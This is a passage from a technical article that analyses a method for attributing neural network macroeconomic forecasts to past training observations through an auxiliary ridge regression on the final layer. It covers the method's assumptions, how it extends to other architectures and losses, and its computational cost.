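where ⁺ marks a generalised inverse and exp is the matrix version of the exponential function. The formula doesn't contain y, so early stopping doesn't prevent a decomposition into past outcomes. It only means that the ordinary ridge formula gives slightly different weights.

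Goulet Coulombe and colleagues support the ridge approximation by citing the close match between the risk curves of early stopping and ridge, where risk is the expected squared error. Ali and colleagues prove that at λ/N = 1/t, early stopping's risk in estimating the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. With the best t for early stopping and the best λ for ridge, early stopping's average risk over a range of possible true coefficients is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge.

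Later work makes the two methods look less alike. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that, under their assumptions, the risk of early-stopped gradient descent is always at most a constant factor times ridge's. On some problems, however, ridge's risk is higher by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size, even with the best λ. They also cite a bound for all smooth convex problems that allows the two methods' coefficients to differ by up to 45 degrees in direction and by a factor of up to about 3.4 in length.

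In any case, similar risk is weak evidence about the weights. Two forecasters can be equally accurate on average while relying on different episodes.

### Dropout, mini-batches and a validation split

The inflation network's other settings push the final layer away from ridge in different ways. During training, dropout switches off each unit at random, here with a probability of 0.2, and scales up the rest to compensate. If it acts on the last hidden layer and the features are otherwise fixed, the average squared error over all the random choices is

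‖y − Hθ‖² + 0.25 Σ_k θ_k² Σ_i H_ik²

where 0.25 is 0.2/0.8. Dropout therefore acts as a ridge penalty that is heavier on features with large values. In the three-observation example, the squared values of each feature add up to 2, so dropout is equivalent to λ = 0.5. In a real network these sums differ across features, and an analyst can allow for this by rescaling every column of H to the same length before running the auxiliary regression.

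Mini-batches add noise because each step uses 32 quarters instead of the full training sample. The gradient matches the full-sample gradient only on average, so g keeps fluctuating instead of settling at zero. This noise can change more than the last decimal places of the coefficients. Wu and colleagues compare full-data gradient descent with stochastic gradient descent that uses each observation once, and find some problems where the first method is far better and others where the second is.

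With plain stochastic gradient descent and fixed features, the coefficients remain linear in the outcomes regardless of batch order, because each update is linear in the outcomes. Adam breaks this linearity because it divides each update by a quantity that depends on the outcomes. That wouldn't matter if training reached the ridge solution, which doesn't depend on the optimizer's path, but the inflation network trains for at most 100 passes through about 200 quarters, or roughly 700 steps.

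The network trains on only about 200 quarters because Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use a subsampling rate of 85% for early stopping. The remaining 35 or so form the validation set that determines when training stops. They should not be rows of H in the auxiliary regression for that network, and their observation weights are zero. They still influence the forecast, because different outcomes in those quarters might have stopped training earlier or later. The weights are conditional on the stopping time, just as ordinary ridge weights are conditional on the λ chosen by cross-validation.

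### What the 99% figure documents

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues try different values of λ and keep the one whose out-of-sample forecasts come closest to the network's. "In practice," they write, "the replication accuracy is always higher than 99%."

The procedure isn't as circular as it may sound, because it uses the network's forecasts for the new quarters but not the outcomes. An analyst can therefore follow it before the outcomes are known. A single λ also cannot fit an arbitrary set of many forecasts, so closely matching all 17 quarters in the inflation test suggests that the ridge regression behaves much like the final layer.

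But they don't define replication accuracy, report it for each model or give the values of λ. It's also unclear whether the figure applies to each of the 30 networks or to their average, where individual errors could cancel out. The possible error depends heavily on the definition. If 99% means that each forecast is within 1% of the network's, a forecast of 4% inflation is off by at most 0.04 percentage points. If it is an R², the share of the variation in the network's forecasts that the auxiliary regression reproduces, the typical error can be a tenth of the forecasts' standard deviation, or 0.3 points when the standard deviation is 3 points. A few extreme forecasts, such as those for 2020, could also dominate an R² and hide larger relative errors in calm quarters.

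Under any of these definitions, the figure is evidence that the contributions add up to almost the right forecast, but it doesn't measure whether the individual weights are right.

### The same forecast from different weights

The three-observation example shows how far apart the two can be. Moving λ from 1 to 0 raises the forecast from 3 to 3.33, or 11%, but raises the first weight from 0.75 to 1.33, or 78%. It's even possible for the weights to change while the forecast stays exactly the same:

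| Final layer | Weights | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 0 | 1.33, −0.67, 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.2 | 1.15, −0.52, 0.63 | 3.33 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.75, −0.25, 0.5 | 3 |
| Gradient descent, stopped early | 0.54, −0.09, 0.45 | 3 |

For every λ between 0 and 0.2, the forecast stays within 0.3% of 3.33, but the negative weight on observation 2 is over a quarter larger at one end of the range than at the other. An analyst who accepts anything above 99% accuracy would have no reason to prefer one of these values of λ to another.

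The last row of the table is more worrying. It comes from the exact formula for early stopping, with training stopped when the forecast is 3. Suppose the actual network was trained this way and an analyst looks for a λ that matches its forecast. Only λ = 1 does, and the replication error is then zero. But the auxiliary regression gives observation 2 a weight of −0.25 instead of its true weight of −0.09, so its contribution appears to be −1 instead of −0.36.

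A second new case, (0, 1), would reveal the problem, because the early-stopped network forecasts 2.13 and the auxiliary regression forecasts 2.5. Matching many varied forecasts is therefore much better evidence than matching one. Plotting Hᵀ(y − Hθ) against the coefficients would also reveal the problem, because the ratio is 1.24 for one feature and 1.51 for the other.

Even a perfect match for every possible new case would not prove that the weights are correct. Each forecast supplies only one equation, wy = ŷ, for about 200 unknown weights. A weight is supposed to measure how the forecast would change if a past outcome had been different, but the match uses only the outcomes that occurred. A direct check would change one past outcome slightly, retrain the final layer from the same starting point with the same batches and frozen features, and compare the change in the forecast with the weight.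 The published results for the inflation network do not include this check.

Errors that move weight between quarters with similar outcomes are the most likely to escape notice, because they hardly affect the forecast. They do little harm if the two quarters are neighbours in the same recession, since the episode's total weight stays about the same, but they change the historical comparison if one quarter is in 1974 and the other in 1980. A sensible precaution is to plot the weights for every λ that replicates the forecasts well enough, and to rely only on the episodes that stand out in all of the plots. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list confidence bands for the weights as future work. Ideally, these bands would account for uncertainty about λ as well as sampling error.

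### More features than quarters

With 400 hidden features and only about 200 quarters in each training subsample, the rows of H can be linearly independent. If they are, a ridge regression with λ = 0 fits every training outcome exactly, and its forecast for a training quarter gives that quarter a weight of one and all the others zero. A tiny λ gives nearly the same fit and weights.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that λ should typically be small, both to make the matrix inverse computable and to approximate any regularisation left over from training. Whether a given λ is small enough to interpolate the data depends on the size of K, so this advice doesn't determine how closely their auxiliary regressions fit the training data. A network with dropout and early stopping usually won't fit every past quarter exactly, so an analyst should compare the network's and the auxiliary regression's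 fitted values in the training sample as well as their new forecasts. If the regression fits the training sample much better than the network does, the regression's weights describe a different model from the network.

Small values of λ can also make the weights large and unstable. Moving a new case one unit along a combination of features can add a vector of length up to 1/(2√λ) to its weights, which is 0.5 for λ = 1 but 50 for λ = 0.0001. The largest effects come from combinations that barely vary in the training data, which early stopping also hardly fits. If the new cases have little of these combinations, the forecasts will not show that λ is too small.

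With surplus features, part of a forecast can also come from the final layer's random starting coefficients, a problem no λ can fix. Suppose there is a single training observation with features (1, 0) and outcome 2, and the final-layer coefficients start at (0, 0.5). Gradient descent without weight decay moves the first coefficient to 2 but never changes the second, because the observation's second feature is 0. For a new case with features (1, 1), the forecast is 2.5, of which 2 comes from the training outcome and 0.5 from the second coefficient's random starting value.

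With 400 features and 200 rows, at least 200 combinations of features are absent from the training data in this sense. A fully trained, unpenalised final layer satisfies the least-squares conditions, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues rightly say, but those conditions therefore don't determine its forecasts for new cases. Wu and colleagues note that gradient descent on a linear regression with more coefficients than observations converges to the solution with the smallest coefficients, which is the limit of ridge as λ goes to zero. This holds only if the descent starts from zero, as in their version of the method, or from another point with no component in the absent combinations. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) gives a formula for the path from any starting point, with or without a ridge penalty.

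In a real network, the absent combinations change as the earlier layers learn, so the leftover is harder to calculate, but averaging over the 30 networks should reduce it. If the random starting values are as likely to be negative as positive, and the leftovers are roughly independent across networks, the average leftover is typically between a fifth and a sixth the size of a single network's.

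## Which network architectures does it cover?

The derivation requires a final layer that is linear in its coefficients and a training loss made of squared errors, but it doesn't restrict the earlier layers. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues therefore argue that the method works for recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks as well as for plain feed-forward ones. The algebra supports this claim, but they report results for only two networks, and still presented only those two in March 2026. They are the feed-forward network of the inflation example and the Hemisphere Neural Network, a feed-forward design with separate blocks for different groups of inputs.

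Nobody seems to have published a test on the other families. The macroforecast package calculates observation weights for ridge regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not yet for any neural network.

### The contents of H

An analyst gets H by running every training case through the trained network with dropout off and recording the inputs to the final layer. The column counts below are for networks of plausible size.

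| Network | One row of H | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, 400 units per layer | Outputs of the last hidden layer, after its nonlinear function | 400 |
| Recurrent or LSTM, 64 units | Hidden state after the last period of the input window | 64 |
| Convolutional, 64 filters at 12 positions | Filter outputs, averaged over the positions (pooled) or laid end to end (flattened) | 64 or 768 |
| Transformer, 16 patches of 128 numbers | Patch vectors after the last normalisation: their average, the last one, or all of them end to end | 128 or 2,048 |

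A recurrent network reads its input window one period at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a popular version, also keeps a second list, c. *Seasonal and Quantum-inspired Models for Neutron Monitor Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the equations, which end with

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and every entry of o lies between 0 and 1. Only h enters the final layer, so c does not belong in H. Every entry of h lies between −1 and 1, so with 64 units no inner product can exceed 64. Features produced by max{0, x} have no such ceiling. An extreme quarter like the second of 2020 can therefore inflate the inner products much more in the feed-forward network than in an LSTM.

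A convolutional network slides small filters along the window to detect patterns, such as a jump in oil prices. Pooling discards the position of the pattern, so two windows can count as similar even if the jump came last quarter in one and two years ago in the other. If the features are flattened instead, the jump has to be in the same place in both windows. An economist reading the weights would want to know whether the network uses pooling or flattening.

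Transformers for time series usually cut the window into patches, represent each patch by a vector, and combine information across the vectors through attention. *NanoForecast v0.5* (2026) describes a patch-based model whose point forecast is a linear function of all the final vectors concatenated. Many models normalise the vectors before the final layer. *Aurora-X* (2026), for example, uses RMSNorm, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. Because this division is nonlinear, H must contain the normalised values. RMSNorm also gives all vectors the same length, apart from any learned rescaling of individual features. If the final layer uses the last vector or all of them, the inner product then depends only on the angle between the two cases' vectors, and a quarter twice as extreme as a past one no longer gets twice the weight.

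Transformers also have attention weights, which are easy to confuse with observation weights. *Macro-aware time series forecasting via hierarchical mixed-frequency attention models* (2026) uses attention weights to show which past months in the model's current input matter most to a trading decision. Observation weights apply to the outcomes of training cases, which may lie decades outside the input window.

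Some networks share one set of coefficients across many series. H then has a row for every series at every date, so an inflation forecast also puts weight on past outcomes of payrolls and housing starts. With 245 series and 235 quarters, there would be 57,575 weights, and the explanation would lose much of the appeal of a short list.

### A test of a different dual form

The closest existing experiment on a recurrent network comes from Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. They use the fact that gradient descent builds up a linear layer by adding one small update after another. The layer's output for a new input x is therefore

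W₀x + Σₜ ⟨xₜ, x⟩ eₜ

where W₀ holds the starting coefficients, xₜ is an input that the layer received during training, and eₜ is the error signal that followed (minus the learning rate times the gradient at the layer's output). This holds exactly for every linear layer, whatever the loss, and involves no λ. Irie and colleagues applied it to image classifiers with two hidden layers and to LSTM language models trained on a small book and on WikiText-2.

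However, their formula attributes forecasts to error signals instead of outcomes, and it adds a term each time training uses a case. With about 700 steps of 32 quarters each, the inflation network would have over 22,000 terms. That network was also trained with Adam, which rescales the updates, so the formula wouldn't apply without changes. The experiments show that a dual form of an LSTM can be computed, but not how closely an auxiliary ridge regression reproduces an LSTM's forecasts, which would be easy to check.

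### Several horizons

A network can forecast several horizons at once by giving each horizon its own final-layer coefficients. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a transformer that does this, trained on the squared error averaged over horizons. Because all horizons share the same features, the forecasts for the next quarter and the next year have the same observation weights. The next-quarter forecast applies these weights to the outcomes one quarter after each past window, and the next-year forecast applies them to the outcomes four quarters after.

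By contrast, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues fit each horizon separately, so their networks' weights can differ across horizons. If a joint network shows the same historical parallels at every horizon, that results from its design and is not a finding about the economy.

Other networks forecast one step at a time and feed each forecast back in as an input. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) uses a version of this in a small recurrent model for macroeconomic data. The weights for the second step take the first forecast as given, so they miss the influence that past outcomes had through that forecast.

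### Direct links and rescaled windows

Some networks have a direct link from the raw inputs x to the forecast, so that ŷ = hθ + xβ. The inputs then become extra columns of H. If X is the table of training inputs and the penalty on both sets of coefficients is the same, the weights are

w = (hHᵀ + xXᵀ)(HHᵀ + XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The two terms in the first bracket split each weight into a part from the learned features and a part from the direct link. Goulet Coulombe made a similar split for boosted trees combined with linear terms, reporting a linear part and a tree part for every past quarter. If the link has no trained coefficients, as when the network adds its output to the latest value of the series, the analyst subtracts that value from each outcome before the regression. The contributions then come from past changes instead of past levels.

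Many recent networks also rescale each input window. They subtract the window's mean μ and divide by its spread s, forecast in these units, and convert the result back. If training measures errors in the rescaled units, the forecast is

ŷ = μ + s Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − μᵢ)/sᵢ

Suppose inflation in the current window has a mean of 6% and a spread of 2 points. A past window had a mean of 3% and a spread of 1 point, and was followed by inflation of 5%, two spreads above its mean. With a weight of 0.5, this past case adds one current spread, or 2 points, to the current mean. The model carries over how far the past outcome was from its own window's mean, measured in spreads, so a period of low inflation can push a forecast well above 6%. A chart of contributions needs a separate bar for the current mean, since it comes from the input.

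If the training loss uses errors in the original units, volatile windows have more influence on the fit. The analyst can account for this by multiplying each row of H by sᵢ and regressing yᵢ − μᵢ on the scaled rows.

### Forecasts of the variance

A network can forecast both an outcome and how uncertain that forecast is. In *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, Goulet Coulombe (2022) added a block for inflation volatility and changed the loss accordingly. The network predicted that its forecasts for the last two quarters of 2020 would be very unreliable.

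The usual loss for this purpose divides each squared error by the variance σᵢ² that the network assigns to that case. Given those variances, the final layer solves a weighted regression, and the observation weights become

w = hHᵀ(K + λD)⁻¹

where D is a diagonal matrix of the σᵢ². In the earlier example of a single past case that exactly repeats the present, with an inner product of 5 and λ = 5, the weight is still 0.5 if the variance is 1 but falls to 5/(5 + 20) = 0.2 if the variance is 4. Quarters that the network considers noisy therefore lose weight even when they closely resemble the present. The formula explains only the forecast of the outcome, and it takes the variances as given although they also depend on past outcomes.

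### The Hemisphere Neural Network

The Hemisphere Neural Network follows the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation, expected inflation and slack in the economy. Goulet Coulombe sorts the inputs into groups and gives each group its own sub-network, or hemisphere. In the simpler version, the forecast is the sum of four components: long-run expectations, short-run expectations, the output gap (the strength of demand relative to capacity) and commodity prices. H can then combine the last hidden layers of the four sub-networks side by side, and K is the sum of four kernel matrices, one for each sub-network. An analyst could therefore report how much of the weight on 1974 comes from similar commodity prices and how much from a similar output gap.

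Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use a second version with seven sub-networks, which multiplies some of them together:

ŷ = L(t) + a₁(t)S₁ + a₂(t)S₂ + a₃(t)S₃

L is the long-run trend, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ stand for short-run expectations, the output gap and commodity prices. The sub-networks a₁, a₂ and a₃ take only the date t as input and determine how strongly each component affects inflation at that time. Their outputs pass through an absolute value so they can't be negative.

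Some of the last-layer coefficients multiply each other, so the forecast is no longer linear in all of them at once. If the a's stay fixed, it is still linear in the coefficients of L and the S components. H then contains the last hidden layer of L and those of the three S sub-networks, each multiplied by its a(t). With 400 units for each S and 100 for the trend, H has 1,300 columns. The appendix defines each hemisphere's features separately and does not explain how the products enter the auxiliary regression, but this is the natural way to include them.

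The multiplication affects how similar two quarters are. Suppose the output-gap features of two quarters have an inner product of 10. This adds 10 to their overall similarity if a₂ is 1 in both quarters, but only 2.5 if a₂ is 0.5 in both. Goulet Coulombe found that the coefficient on the output gap fell sharply in the early 1980s, so having similar output gaps adds less to the similarity of two recent quarters than to that of two quarters in the 1970s.

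### Losses and outputs that break the formula

Squared error is special because its derivative is proportional to the error, which makes the condition for the minimum linear in the outcomes. For a model with only a constant and the outcomes 2, 4 and 5, squared error gives the mean, 3.67, with a weight of one third on each outcome. Absolute error gives the median, 4. Raising the 5 to 50 leaves the median unchanged, but raising the 4 to 6 moves it to 5. No fixed set of weights can produce the median in every case, because the weights depend on the outcomes.

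With a ridge penalty, the representer theorem covers these losses, so the forecast is still a sum over training cases, Σ⟨h, hᵢ⟩αᵢ. But the representer values αᵢ are no longer weighted sums of outcomes. For example, quantile loss trains a network to forecast a chosen percentile. For the 90th percentile, αᵢ is 0.9/(2λ) if the outcome was above the fitted value and −0.1/(2λ) if it was below, so an outcome 10 points above the fitted value has the same αᵢ as one 0.1 points above it.

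Huber loss, a milder case, squares errors up to a threshold δ and grows linearly beyond it. The fit is the same as a ridge regression on adjusted outcomes, where any outcome more than δ from its fitted value is moved to exactly δ away. An analyst can therefore apply the ordinary weights to the adjusted outcomes, as long as the chart makes clear that the values for the extreme quarters have been adjusted.

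Nonlinear outputs cause a separate problem. The trading model in *Macro-aware time series forecasting via hierarchical mixed-frequency attention models* calculates a linear score from an LSTM's hidden state, then applies tanh to turn it into a position between −1 and 1. Past positions are model outputs, so there are no observed outcomes to weight. When a forecast only has to be positive, a simple solution is to train the network on the logarithm of the outcome. The contributions then add up to the log of the forecast, and multiplying their exponentials gives the forecast itself.

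### Classification

A network that forecasts whether a recession will occur converts its linear score into a probability with the logistic function, P = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The score is therefore the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). Minimizing the log-loss in training has no closed-form solution, so Goulet Coulombe and colleagues fit an auxiliary kernel logistic regression and find the αᵢ by gradient descent with a variant of Adam. Random forests don't need this step because their probability is already an average of past outcomes coded as zeros and ones.

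In the auxiliary regression, a past month contributes ⟨h, hᵢ⟩αᵢ to the log-odds of a recession, where αᵢ is proportional to the outcome (1 for a recession, 0 otherwise) minus the fitted probability. A month of expansion that resembles the present therefore lowers the log-odds. If the contribution were instead an observation weight times the outcome, every month without a recession would contribute zero.

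These contributions add up to the log-odds in any order. Probabilities behave differently because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Suppose the log-odds start at −3, a probability of 5%, and that the 1970s add 2 and the financial crisis adds 3:

| Order | Rise in probability from the 1970s | Rise from the financial crisis | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s first | 22 points | 61 points | 88% |
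| Financial crisis first | 38 points | 45 points | 88% |

A running total from the oldest month to the newest adds the months in calendar order, and there is no other reason to choose that order. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues acknowledge this but still plot probabilities because debates about recession risk use them. They found the distortion tolerable in their applications. Showing the log-odds next to the probabilities would be safer, especially when the final probability is close to 0 or 1.

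### Echo state networks

The decomposition is exact by construction for an echo state network, a recurrent network whose hidden coefficients stay at their random starting values while training fits only the output layer. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) uses such networks, with a ridge penalty on the output layer, to forecast quarterly US GDP growth from 33 monthly and daily series. H contains the network's states, λ is known, and there is no replication error.

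Past outcomes don't affect the states of an echo state network, so the weights on the training observations stay the same even if an analyst changes a past outcome and retrains the whole model with the same settings. This makes echo state networks useful for checking software that calculates these weights. The drawback is that the features don't adapt to the outcome, so two quarters count as similar if they drive the same random system into similar states.

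The forecasts can still be good. Ballarin and colleagues combined many of these networks and cut the mean squared error by up to 54% compared with forecasting the historical average. The networks' observation weights combine in the same proportions as their forecasts. But one of the two best combination methods, Follow-the-Leader, uses only the network with the smallest total loss so far. When a different network takes the lead, all the observation weights can shift from one quarter to the next, even if the economy has hardly changed.

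### Pretrained models

Developers train time-series foundation models once, on a large collection of series, and users then apply them to their own data. In zero-shot use, the user supplies the history of a series as input, and the model's coefficients don't change. Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) accepts up to 8,192 past periods, enough for all the quarters since 1961. Inflation in 1974 is then an input rather than a training outcome, so measuring its effect requires a method that explains forecasts by their inputs.

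The dual formula would attribute a forecast to outcomes in the pretraining data. Carriero and colleagues put the pretraining data of Google's TimesFM at about 100 billion observations. The pretraining data of Chronos-2 include artificial series that Ansari and colleagues generated by combining random trends, cycles and other processes. A large weight on one of these artificial series would have no economic meaning.

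The output layers of recent models cause further difficulties:

- *Chronos-2* (2025), the first report on that model, describes a residual block that produces 21 quantiles, and *CITRAS-FM* (2026) uses a residual network for nine.
- MACROCAST and the model in *Falcon-X* (2026) have linear output layers, but both train them with quantile loss. Falcon-X also applies a nonlinear transformation when it converts forecasts back to the original units.
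- *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) describes TimesFM-2.5 as having a residual output block and a squared-error loss. In the newer TimesFM-3, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), the point forecast is the median.
- Among the models in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), Toto produces a mixture of Student-t distributions and Sundial generates random samples.

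A residual block usually consists of a small hidden layer plus a direct link around it. Its last step is therefore linear in the hidden layer and the block's input together, so H can contain both. The loss is a bigger problem than the residual blocks, because an auxiliary ridge regression on the features of a quantile model estimates a mean, which can be far from the median when outcomes are skewed.

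Fine-tuning, which continues training on the user's own data, makes it possible again to explain forecasts by familiar quarters. The simplest way is to freeze the pretrained layers and fit a new linear output layer by ridge regression. Each forecast then decomposes exactly into contributions from only the user's outcomes, although the pretraining data still determine which quarters count as similar.

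If fine-tuning instead starts from the pretrained output coefficients θ₀ and a penalty keeps the new ones close to them, the forecast, with the features fixed, is

ŷ = hθ₀ + Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − hᵢθ₀)

The new forecast is the pretrained output layer's forecast plus a weighted sum of its past errors. Suppose the pretrained layer forecasts 3% and would have forecast 4% for a past quarter in which inflation was 5%. Its error for that quarter is one percentage point, so with a weight of 0.5, the quarter raises the new forecast to 3.5%. Only the 0.5-point increase is attributed to the past quarter, and the original 3% remains unexplained.

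Fine-tuning may also make the forecasts worse. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guerron-Quintana and colleagues in which fine-tuning Chronos-2 on a short macroeconomic sample made it less accurate for most combinations of variable and horizon, apparently because of overfitting. Another study they cite found little benefit from fine-tuning large models on such data.

Carriero and colleagues pretrain MACROCAST on about ten million artificial series. They then fine-tune it on simulated series rather than directly on the short historical record. They generate these simulations from standard econometric models, which they estimate on the data available at each date. Because all of MACROCAST's training outcomes are artificial, no actual quarter would have an observation weight even if it used squared error. Real data affect the forecast only as inputs and through the models that generate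 the simulations.

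## What extra computation does it need?

For a network as small as the one in the inflation example, the extra work is one more pass over the data and a ridge regression with about 200 rows. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues describe it as "little to no additional computations". The analyst doesn't have to retrain anything, but needs the trained network and the exact data it was trained on.

### The procedure

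For one network, the steps are:

1. Load the trained network and switch it to evaluation mode, which turns off dropout.
2. Run it once over its N training cases and the new cases. Save the numbers that enter the final layer as H and h, with a column of ones if the final layer has a constant. Save the network's forecasts too.
3. Calculate K = HHᵀ, or HᵀH if there are fewer features than training cases.
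4. For each λ on a grid, such as the powers of ten from 10⁻⁸ to 100, calculate the ridge forecasts for the new cases. Keep the λ that brings them closest to the network's forecasts.
5. For each new case, solve (K + λI)wᵀ = Hhᵀ to get the weights.
6. Multiply each weight by its outcome and add up the contributions. Subtract the total from the network's forecast to get the replication error.

An ensemble requires repeating all six steps for each network, with a separate λ for each because the scale of the hidden features can differ. Any quarter that a network did not train on gets a weight of zero for that network, and the weights are then averaged across networks. It's best to check each network's replication errors before averaging, since errors of opposite sign cancel out.

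A check between steps 2 and 3 should confirm that multiplying h by the network's own final-layer coefficients, and adding the constant if there is one, reproduces the network's forecast up to rounding. If it doesn't, H and h were probably taken from the wrong place, for example from before the nonlinear function, or dropout was still on. If the forecasts match but the replication error in step 6 is still large, the ridge approximation is the cause.

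Neural network software usually stores numbers to about seven significant digits, which can also cause rounding problems. With 235 quarters and 400 features of ordinary size, the largest eigenvalue of K can be in the tens of thousands, so rounding errors can reach a few thousandths, much larger than a λ of 0.0001. Converting H to double precision (about 16 digits) before step 3 prevents this.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues standardise their data before training, but the weights need no conversion afterwards. The standard deviation cancels out, so the forecast in the original units is μ + Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ), where μ is the average training outcome.

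### Which matrix to use

The two formulas for the weights give the same result but need different amounts of computation. The table gives the number of multiplications for each step. Software can avoid up to half of them in the first four rows because both matrices are symmetric.

| Step | Formula | N = 235, m = 400 | N = 1 million, m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form K | N²m | 22 million | 10¹⁵ |
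| Factor K + λI | N³/3 | 4 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Form HᵀH | m²N | 38 million | 10¹² |
| Factor HᵀH + λI | m³/3 | 21 million | 3 × 10⁸ |
| One forecast's weights, using K | Nm + N² | 150,000 | 10¹² |
| One forecast's weights, using HᵀH | m² + mN | 250,000 | 10⁹ |

Factoring a matrix means splitting it into triangular pieces, which lets you solve equations involving the matrix quickly without calculating its inverse.

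Using the smaller matrix takes less computation, so the choice depends on whether N or m is larger. For the inflation network, using K takes 26 million multiplications and using HᵀH takes 59 million. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that the dual formula takes far less computation when the regressors greatly outnumber the observations. This matters more for a ridge regression on the 1,732 raw inputs, where the dual formula takes about 1/24 as much computation as the alternative, than for a network that has already reduced them to 400 features. Monthly data from April 1961 to the end of 2019 would give 705 training cases, more than the 400 features, so HᵀH would be the better choice.

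Both matrices take less computation than the forward pass. The inflation network has about a million coefficients, so the forward pass takes about a million multiplications per quarter, or about 255 million for the 235 training quarters and 17 new ones. Training takes much more. Each pass over the roughly 200 quarters in a subsample takes about 470 million multiplications, including calculating gradients, so the maximum of 100 passes takes 47 billion. Explaining the forecasts would add less than 1% to that, or about 6% if early stopping ended training after ten passes.

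If the network stays the same from one quarter to the next, as in the inflation test, so do H and K. A new forecast then needs only a forward pass, a new set of weights, and a check that the old λ still replicates the network well.

### A million observations

With a million training cases and 1,000 features, K is too large to use, since it would have 10¹² entries and fill eight terabytes. But HᵀH has only a million entries, and the analyst can build it up in batches without holding all of H in memory. At 100 billion multiplications per second, forming it takes ten seconds. Listing one forecast's weights then takes about a billion multiplications, so the time depends mostly on how fast the computer can read H.

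The result is a list of a million weights for each forecast. Reading one weight per second without stopping would take more than eleven days, so the list becomes too long to read well before it takes too much computation to produce.

Totals for groups are both easier to read and cheaper. For a group g of training cases, the combined contribution is

Σ wᵢyᵢ = h(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ Σ hᵢᵀyᵢ

where both sums run over the cases in g and hᵢ is the row of H for case i. The sum on the right is a list of 1,000 numbers that the analyst calculates once and reuses for every forecast. A bank could therefore split a loss forecast among twenty years of past loans with about a million multiplications instead of a billion, and without ever listing the individual weights. Whether "loans made in 2007" is a meaningful group is a separate question, but at least people know something about 2007.

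### One factorisation for every λ

The search over λ seems to require factoring K + λI again for each value. It doesn't if the analyst first calculates the eigendecomposition K = QDQᵀ, where D is diagonal and the columns of Q are perpendicular and of length one. Adding λI to K just adds λ to each diagonal entry of D, so

(K + λI)⁻¹ = Q(D + λI)⁻¹Qᵀ

and Q stays the same for every λ. In the earlier example with three observations, the eigenvalues of K are 3, 1 and 0, and the forecast for the new case (2, 0) becomes

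ŷ = 16/(3 + λ) − 2/(1 + λ)

The 16 and the −2 come from the data and don't change with λ. Setting λ to 0, 0.2, 1 and 10 gives forecasts of 3.33, 3.33, 3 and 1.05, the same as before. The weights have the same form. Observation 1's weight is 1/(3 + λ) + 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.75 when λ is 1.

An eigendecomposition takes roughly ten to thirty times as much computation as a single factorisation. After that, trying another λ on all 17 inflation forecasts takes only about 4,000 multiplications and as many divisions, compared with over 4 million multiplications to factor the matrix again. The eigendecomposition therefore takes less computation overall once the grid has more than a few dozen values. With 235 quarters, either method is fast, and the main benefit is convenience. Plotting the weights for every λ that replicates the forecasts well, to check whether the weights are stable, takes almost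 no extra computation. When m is smaller than N, the same method works with HᵀH.

### Two seconds or thousands of training runs

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that evaluating the different values of λ takes less than two seconds on a standard computer for their sample sizes. They don't specify whether this is for one network or all 30, but either is plausible, because factoring K from scratch for 100 values of λ in each of 30 networks would take about 13 billion multiplications, which a good linear algebra library can do in that time.

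"Explaining neural network forecasts by their training observations through the linear final layer" contrasts its method with Shapley values for training observations, which average the effect of adding an observation over many subsets of the data and require retraining the model repeatedly. Even the simplest retraining method, leaving out one quarter at a time, would take 235 × 30 = 7,050 training runs for the inflation ensemble, or almost ten hours at five seconds per run.

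Exact Shapley values would require training on every subset of the 235 quarters, about 5 × 10⁷⁰ in all. In practice, one can add the quarters one at a time in random order, retrain after each addition, and average the results over many orders. With 100 orders, this takes 23,500 training runs per network and 705,000 for the ensemble. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues acknowledge that approximations can reduce the computation, but object that they often rest on restrictive or unconventional assumptions.

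The comparison is somewhat unfair to the retraining methods, because their extra computation lets the hidden features change when the data change, whereas the observation weights hold the features fixed. If leave-one-out also held them fixed, it would not require retraining the network and would need about as little computation as the weights.

Some of the time saved could be used to test the weights directly, by changing one past outcome and retraining only the final layer. Retraining 400 coefficients instead of a million takes about 16 million multiplications for 100 passes over 200 quarters. Repeating the test for each of the 200 quarters would take about 3 billion multiplications, well below the maximum for training one network.

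### What to keep from training

The calculation is cheap only if the analyst has saved the right things:

- the trained coefficients of every network in the ensemble
- the exact inputs and outcomes for the training cases, and the inputs for the new cases
- the preprocessing, including the transformation of each series, the lags and moving averages, and the means and standard deviations used to standardise the data
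- the list of quarters that each network trained on, separate from those in its validation set

Downloading the inputs again later is risky because statistical agencies revise their data. The GDP growth reported for a given quarter can change considerably within a few years, and the network would then compute hidden features from different values than those it was trained on. The list of training quarters is easy to lose if the software draws the subsamples internally, and without it the analyst can't keep the validation quarters out of H.

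None of this takes much space. At four bytes per number, the coefficients of all 30 networks fill about 120 megabytes. To explain only forecasts already made, a forecaster can instead save H, h, the outcomes and the network's forecasts right after training. H, h and the outcomes take less than a megabyte per network in double precision. Testing the weights by retraining the final layer also requires its starting coefficients and the order of the batches, or the random seed that generates both.

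### Software

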